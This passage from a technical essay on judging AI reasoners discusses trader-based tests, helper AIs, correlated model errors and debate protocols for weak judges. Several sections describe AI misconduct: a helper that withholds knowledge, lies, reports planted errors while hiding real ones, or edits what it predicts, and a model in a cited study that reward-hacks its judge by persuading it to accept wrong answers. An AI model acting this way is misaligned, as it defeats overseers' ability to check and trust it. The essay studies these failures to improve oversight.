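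A different AI system could also prove that G stops, if it assumed that A was accurate, so this limit doesn't show that humans are better reasoners than machines. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from Lucas and Penrose's disputed argument that Gödel's theorems show human mathematicians can do things no machine can. They also say that a system might have useful versions of all three properties under less strict definitions. But they prove a similar limit for systems that give calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

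### Predictors that withstand stronger tests

Despite the limit on traders that can run the reasoner, some predictors can withstand tests far larger than themselves, as Dwork and Tankala (2025) showed in *Supersimulators*. In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan had proved that, for any target, some predictor withstands all tests up to a chosen size, but their predictor was larger than the tests. Two arguments in the 2009 paper and one in later work had seemed to show that the predictor had to be larger.

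The theorem applies to any fixed rule that assigns a true or false answer to each n-bit question. For every such rule, there is a size s and a predictor of size at most s that passes every test of size up to s¹⁰⁰. Passing a test means that the test has an advantage of at most 0.10 in distinguishing the true answers from answers drawn at random using the predictor's probabilities. The size s depends on the rule and lies between n and n^(10^300).

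The proof starts with a predictor that assigns 0.50 to every question and improves it until it passes. The initial average squared error is 0.25. At each stage, the proof looks for a test that is much larger than the current predictor and has an advantage of more than 0.10. If no such test exists, the predictor passes. Otherwise, the proof moves the predictions by up to 0.10 in the direction the test indicates, which reduces the average squared error by at least 0.0075. Since the error can't fall below zero, at most 33 corrections are possible. Each correction builds the test into the predictor and allows larger tests at the next stage, which is why the possible sizes have such a wide range.

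This doesn't contradict the two arguments from 2009, because they fix the predictor's size first and then choose a target too complex for a predictor of that size. The target is still simple enough for a somewhat larger test to compute, so that test distinguishes the predictor from the target. Dwork and Tankala fix the target first and then choose a size to suit it. A target can make the predictor fail at some stages, but not at every stage. The later argument covers only predictors that run the tests without using the tests' inner workings, and the theorem doesn't require that.

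The predictor can pass these tests and still be far from the truth. If the target is complex enough, no predictor of size s can approximate it closely, but the predictor still passes tests of size s¹⁰⁰. An evaluator may therefore fail to discover how little the reasoner knows, even if its traders are much more powerful than the reasoner.

The theorem is less useful as a guarantee for real systems, because n^(10^300) is beyond any physical computer even for very short questions. The theorem also allows an advantage of 0.10, whereas the logical induction criterion rules out a trader who keeps gaining even 0.01 per question at limited risk.

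### When the outcome depends on the prediction

A test of size s¹⁰⁰ is more than large enough to contain and run the predictor. It still can't profit like the trader that runs the reasoner, because the target doesn't depend on the predictor's output. If the question is whether a patient survived, the test can compute that the predictor's output is 0.70, but this doesn't reveal whether the patient survived. For the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.50", however, computing the price is enough to determine whether the sentence is true.

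Correcting the predictor also fails on this sentence. At a price of 0.50 the sentence is false, so the squared error is 0.25 and the correction is to lower the price. Lowering it to 0.40 makes the sentence true and raises the error to 0.36. No price has an error below 0.25, so the corrections never make progress.

A predictor can pass even the tests with code access for the same reason. Dwork and colleagues assume that the prediction doesn't affect the patient's outcome, so reading the program doesn't reveal who survived. Dwork and Tankala point out that the earlier construction for code access already implied that their predictors exist. In practice, though, predictions can affect outcomes. If doctors give extra treatment to every patient whose predicted chance of survival is below 50 per cent, the predictions influence who survives, and the theorem no longer applies.

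When outcomes don't depend on predictions, a test with enough computing power to run the predictor doesn't need to be shown its predictions. Dwork and Tankala note that a predictor that withstands tests slightly larger than itself must therefore be approximately calibrated and, once its predictions are rounded, multicalibrated. If it withstands tests large enough to run it q times, it also withstands tests that make q queries. An evaluator too weak to run the reasoner can't compute the reasoner's prices itself, but it can get the same information by asking the reasoner for more of them.

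## What is gained by letting the traders consult other AI systems?

An evaluator that can't run stronger traders can let its traders ask another AI system for help. This system may be far more capable than the evaluator, but it may also be mistaken or have aims of its own. Its bad advice does little harm if the questions will be settled, because traders who follow it lose their money. If the questions will never be settled, traders can rely only on advice they can check themselves.

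### Traders that ask for help

The widened class contains every trader the evaluator can run, and now a trader may also send questions to the helper and use the replies. It asks these questions while writing its strategy, before the day's prices appear, so its orders still change continuously with those prices. In the definition, the helper is a fixed program that always gives the same reply to the same question.

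Adding a helper never weakens the guarantee, because the class of traders still includes those that never contact the helper. It may make the guarantee harder to meet, though. A reasoner that balances the traders' orders, like the logical induction algorithm, now has to consult or imitate the helper too. A helper that could run the reasoner in time would beat it on questions about the reasoner's own prices, as would any trader with that power.

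With a helper, traders can force a reasoner to reveal more of its information. Suppose half the sentences in a test are true, and the reasoner withholds the answers by pricing every sentence at 0.50. If the helper can tell true from false 70 per cent of the time, a trader who buys one share of each sentence the helper calls true and sells one share of each it calls false gains an average of 0.20 per sentence. The reasoner then has to reveal as much as if the traders could tell the true sentences from the false ones themselves. It can still withhold any information the helper lacks.

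The evaluator can get this benefit without trusting the helper. If the helper's advice is no better than chance, a trader that follows it makes no lasting profit and can lose no more than its starting money. If the helper lies and is wrong 70 per cent of the time, a trader that does the opposite gains the same 0.20 per sentence.

Consulting a bad helper slightly increases the evidence the evaluator needs. Suppose an evaluator with 1,000 traders adds 1,000 more that consult the helper. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a lone successful trader must now multiply its money by 40,000 instead of 20,000. A trader that uses Kelly betting and is right 70 per cent of the time against prices of 0.50 typically needs about 129 questions instead of 120.

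A trader can profit with a helper even if the reasoner reasons well. If the helper has read this morning's news and the reasoner hasn't, the trader's gains show only that the helper had newer information. A helper that can influence the answers is a more serious problem. If the question is whether a program will crash, a helper that can edit the program can make its own advice correct.

### Sure gains are easier to check than to find

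On questions that never settle, nobody loses money by following bad advice, so the evaluator needs another way to tell whether the advice is good. An AI adviser can still point out a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a profit whatever the answers are, and the trader can check it without trusting the adviser.

Suppose a reasoner prices A at 0.60, B at 0.50, "A and B" at 0.30, and "A or B" at 0.90. The helper suggests buying one share each of A and B, for 1.10, and selling one share each of the other two sentences, for 1.20. The trades give the trader 0.10 up front, and it then checks the four possible combinations of truth values for A and B.

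| Case | Shares bought pay | Trader owes on shares sold | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Only A true | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Only B true | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The trader's gain is certain even if nobody ever learns whether A or B is true. Finding the trade can take much longer than checking it. If a reasoner has priced 1,000 sentences, there are about 41 billion sets of four to search, and few of them may contain a contradiction. Once the helper names the right set, the trader only has to check four cases.

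Checking also takes much longer when a trade involves many sentences, because each additional basic sentence doubles the number of cases. Thirty sentences have over a billion. A helper can sometimes avoid this by supplying a proof. Suppose thirty sentences form a chain in which each implies the next, and the reasoner prices the first at 0.70 and the last at 0.40. A trader who sells the first and buys the last gains at least 0.30, and can confirm this by checking 29 implications instead of a billion cases. Computer scientists doubt that every sure gain has a short proof, so some Dutch books may be too hard for a weak evaluator even to check.

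A person can also use checks, instead of trust in the model, to decide whether to accept its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol in which acceptance depends only on checks that the answer has passed, and each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance were at most one half for each check, regardless of the results of the others, a false claim would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten checks.

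### Profits that nobody looked for

The guarantee covers every trader in the widened class, including those that nobody has written, but the evaluator sees only the results of the traders it ran. Suppose its helper checks a million a day of the 41 billion sets of four and finds no Dutch book in a month. It has searched less than a thousandth of the sets, so finding that none of its traders made a profit is much weaker than finding that no trader in the class can.

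The evaluator can estimate how well the helper searches by planting errors. It could alter prices in a copy of the list to create 20 Dutch books, then count how many the helper reports. If the helper reports 18 of them but found none in the original list, that is fairly good evidence that the original contains few of that kind. But a helper that can recognise the planted errors might report those and withhold the real ones.

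Even the full guarantee depends on the replies the helper actually gives. If the helper knows how to beat the reasoner but answers "I don't know" to every question on the subject, no trader can use its knowledge. The larger class of traders is then no better at finding errors than the original class.

A copy of the reasoner is also of little use as a source of forecasts. If a trader's order equals the gap between the copy's forecast and the price, it never trades, because the two are always the same. A helper that shares most of the reasoner's errors isn't much better. Suppose the reasoner prices a set of sentences at 0.60 and only 40 per cent are true. The trader gains an average of 0.04 per sentence with a helper that forecasts 0.40, but only 0.004 with one that forecasts 0.58. It could place larger orders in response to small disagreements, but this would also magnify the effect of any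 noise in the helper's forecasts.

A copy may be more useful for searching the whole list of questions for contradictions. If the reasoner priced each question separately, the copy might find some that the reasoner missed.

### Helpers that make the same mistakes

The evaluator might hope to avoid shared errors by choosing a helper from another company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so their measure, called CAPA, counts only agreement beyond that:

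CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.70 on questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree on the right answer with probability 0.49 and on one of the three wrong ones with probability 0.03, or 0.52 in total. If the real models agree with probability 0.76, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.50. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models do.

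Goel and colleagues asked nine language models to judge other models' answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation arose because better models earned better marks, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71 per cent of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67 per cent, although the smaller Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 41 per cent to Llama's 51 per cent.

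They also found that a model can learn more from a helper unlike itself. Stronger models trained on labels from weaker ones improved more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

The most capable helpers may be the most likely to make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on a public leaderboard and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them, but didn't establish why. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in its data. It also reports that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on over 99 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

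Forecasting errors show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If three forecasters have errors of the same average size and the correlation between any two is c, averaging their forecasts multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + 2c)/3. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging lowers this error by only 15 per cent, compared with 53 per cent at 0.20. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome makes even perfect forecasters wrong in the same direction.

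Models can also share an error because one wrong answer is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with how strongly that answer attracts other models.

The effect of shared errors on the evaluator depends on how it combines the advice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent, and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

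Traders can do better than the vote if the questions are settled, because each trader can follow a different model and the one that follows the best model will earn the most. The reasoner then has to be at least about as accurate as that model. To get close to 98.4 per cent, a trader would also need to know which model to follow on each question. If the questions are never settled, the traders' earnings can't be used to tell which model is best.

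### One system sets prices and another looks for errors

The evaluator can have two AI systems argue against each other instead of asking a helper for its opinion. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. In one version, the first system splits a difficult claim into subclaims and the second chooses one to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a subclaim that a human judge can check directly.

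A dishonest debater can defeat this method by splitting a false claim so that nobody can find the false part. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime. Its opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but can't find the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but not which one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

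Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address it by letting the opponent state probabilities instead of choosing where to attack. One system, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, prices its parts:

1. The prover states whether the original claim is true, and the estimator gives it a price.
2. The prover declares this price too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
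3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, which also sets a price for each one.
4. The protocol draws a combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true, scoring it 1 or 0. If the prover called the price too low, it earns this score minus the price. If it called the price too high, it earns the price minus the score. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.
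5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

In effect, the prover is a trader that buys or sells one share of each disputed claim at prices the estimator sets. Suppose a claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator prices the claim at 0 and each subclaim at 0.90. These prices are consistent because the estimator can give each subclaim a 0.10 probability of being the false one. If the prover buys a share of any subclaim, it gains 0.10 nine times in ten and loses 0.90 the other time, so it breaks even on average. A reasoner could also set prices in ignorance and still pass the evaluator's original test, and here the same ability protects an honest estimator that knows an argument is wrong but can't find the error.

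The method works only for arguments that don't depend too heavily on any one part. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing the conclusion would require overturning a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support it, overturning any one of the 50 reverses the conclusion, so ρ is 50. A proof with ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10.

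The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers earn in a debate of depth d, where d measures how many times the prover splits a claim. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest prover that catches an error earns more than it lost earlier. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is. Whatever strategy a prover uses, some estimator can limit its average earnings to the fraction of questions it answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η.

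For example, if ρ is 4 and d is 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256. A prover that answers 70 per cent of questions correctly earns at most 0.7/256 plus η. Training a system to earn more should therefore favour correct answers, as long as η is well below 0.001. If no stable argument is available, an honest prover may lose, but the limit on a dishonest prover's earnings still holds.

In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability. In the corrected version, the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That term is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The theorem also covers only averages over many questions, and the right estimator depends on the prover's strategy.

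*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the last two limits with a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The prover splits the claim and states which subclaims are true. Its opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive, which wins the debate, or chooses a subclaim at random for the next round. Suppose the prover claims that two-thirds of the studies support its conclusion, when at most half do. Then at least a quarter of the studies it cites don't support the conclusion, so a random choice among them has at least that chance of finding a false subclaim.

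With a depth of 3 and a ρ of 4, the opponent catches the lie in at least 1/64 of debates, so over 300 debates it has about a 99 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every branch would take almost a million steps. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a source of answers whose workings it can't examine.

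The judge may need to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem a debate can decide, the number of transcript bits the judge needs to inspect grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. But these theorems all assume that the judge is right about the points they are asked to decide.

### Advisers with competing interests

Debate rewards a system for winning, but real advisers may care more about what the evaluator does with their advice. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user who consults several AI advisers, each with its own utility function. They assume that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility for every action and outcome.

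One example is a doctor whose advisers care about patients but also favour particular companies' drugs. Suppose she has two advisers, and each gains a bonus when she prescribes its own company's drug and loses the same amount when she prescribes its rival's. These gains and losses cancel, so the average of the advisers' aims is exactly the doctor's.

Now suppose both advisers withhold information, and patients lose an average of g. If either adviser revealed everything, the doctor would choose the best treatment and patients would gain g. The advisers' combined payoff would rise by 2g, because the bonuses still cancel, so at least one adviser would do better by revealing everything. In equilibrium, where neither adviser can gain by changing its behaviour alone, g must therefore be zero. Collina and colleagues prove that, in any equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a single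 adviser who shares the user's aims. This version of the result assumes that an adviser can tell the user enough to find the best action.

The result doesn't protect the user from advisers that act together, since an equilibrium only rules out gains from one adviser changing its strategy alone. It also fails if the advisers share a bias. For example, if both favour the same company's drug, no weighted average removes that preference.

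Collina and colleagues tested the assumption by having a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios. One prompt produced the "user's" ratings, and up to 100 rephrasings of it produced the advisers' ratings. The best weighted average of the advisers came substantially closer to the user's ratings than any single adviser did. The same was true of film ratings and of real people's answers to opinion polls. Rephrasing a prompt tends to produce errors in different directions, which averaging reduces. The evidence on correlated mistakes suggests that separately built models may be less varied, but the poll results are encouraging because they compared people with existing language models.

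### Weaker judges with AI help

Experiments on debate test the theorems' assumption that a weak judge can use the help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked weaker models to decide whether stronger ones had solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In one condition, the stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. In the other, a critic (a second instance of the stronger model) also stated whether it agreed and why.

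The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It also shows how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what it had read.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change with a critic, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
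| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the three pairs where it recognised correct answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic to read. The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance, and a simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

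Judging is harder when a model trains on the judge's verdicts, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the true answers.

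The same model played both parts, so a copy can be a useful helper if it is rewarded for finding faults. But the critic could also exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain them. A trader's profits on settled questions don't have this weakness, because a persuasive argument doesn't change the answer.

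People may benefit more than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It didn't improve when they heard from a single adviser assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement. Guessing would be right half the time, so the judges who read debates still ended only modestly above chance. Groups using weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

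Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the methods that Carro and colleagues tried for combining several AI judges significantly improved the group's accuracy.

Elasky and colleagues recommend relying on a critic only after testing whether it recognises correct answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge will check its claims. The evaluator can run the first test only on questions with known answers. For questions that never settle, it has to assume that the critic's advantage carries over, and the experiments on code and logic puzzles don't test that assumption.
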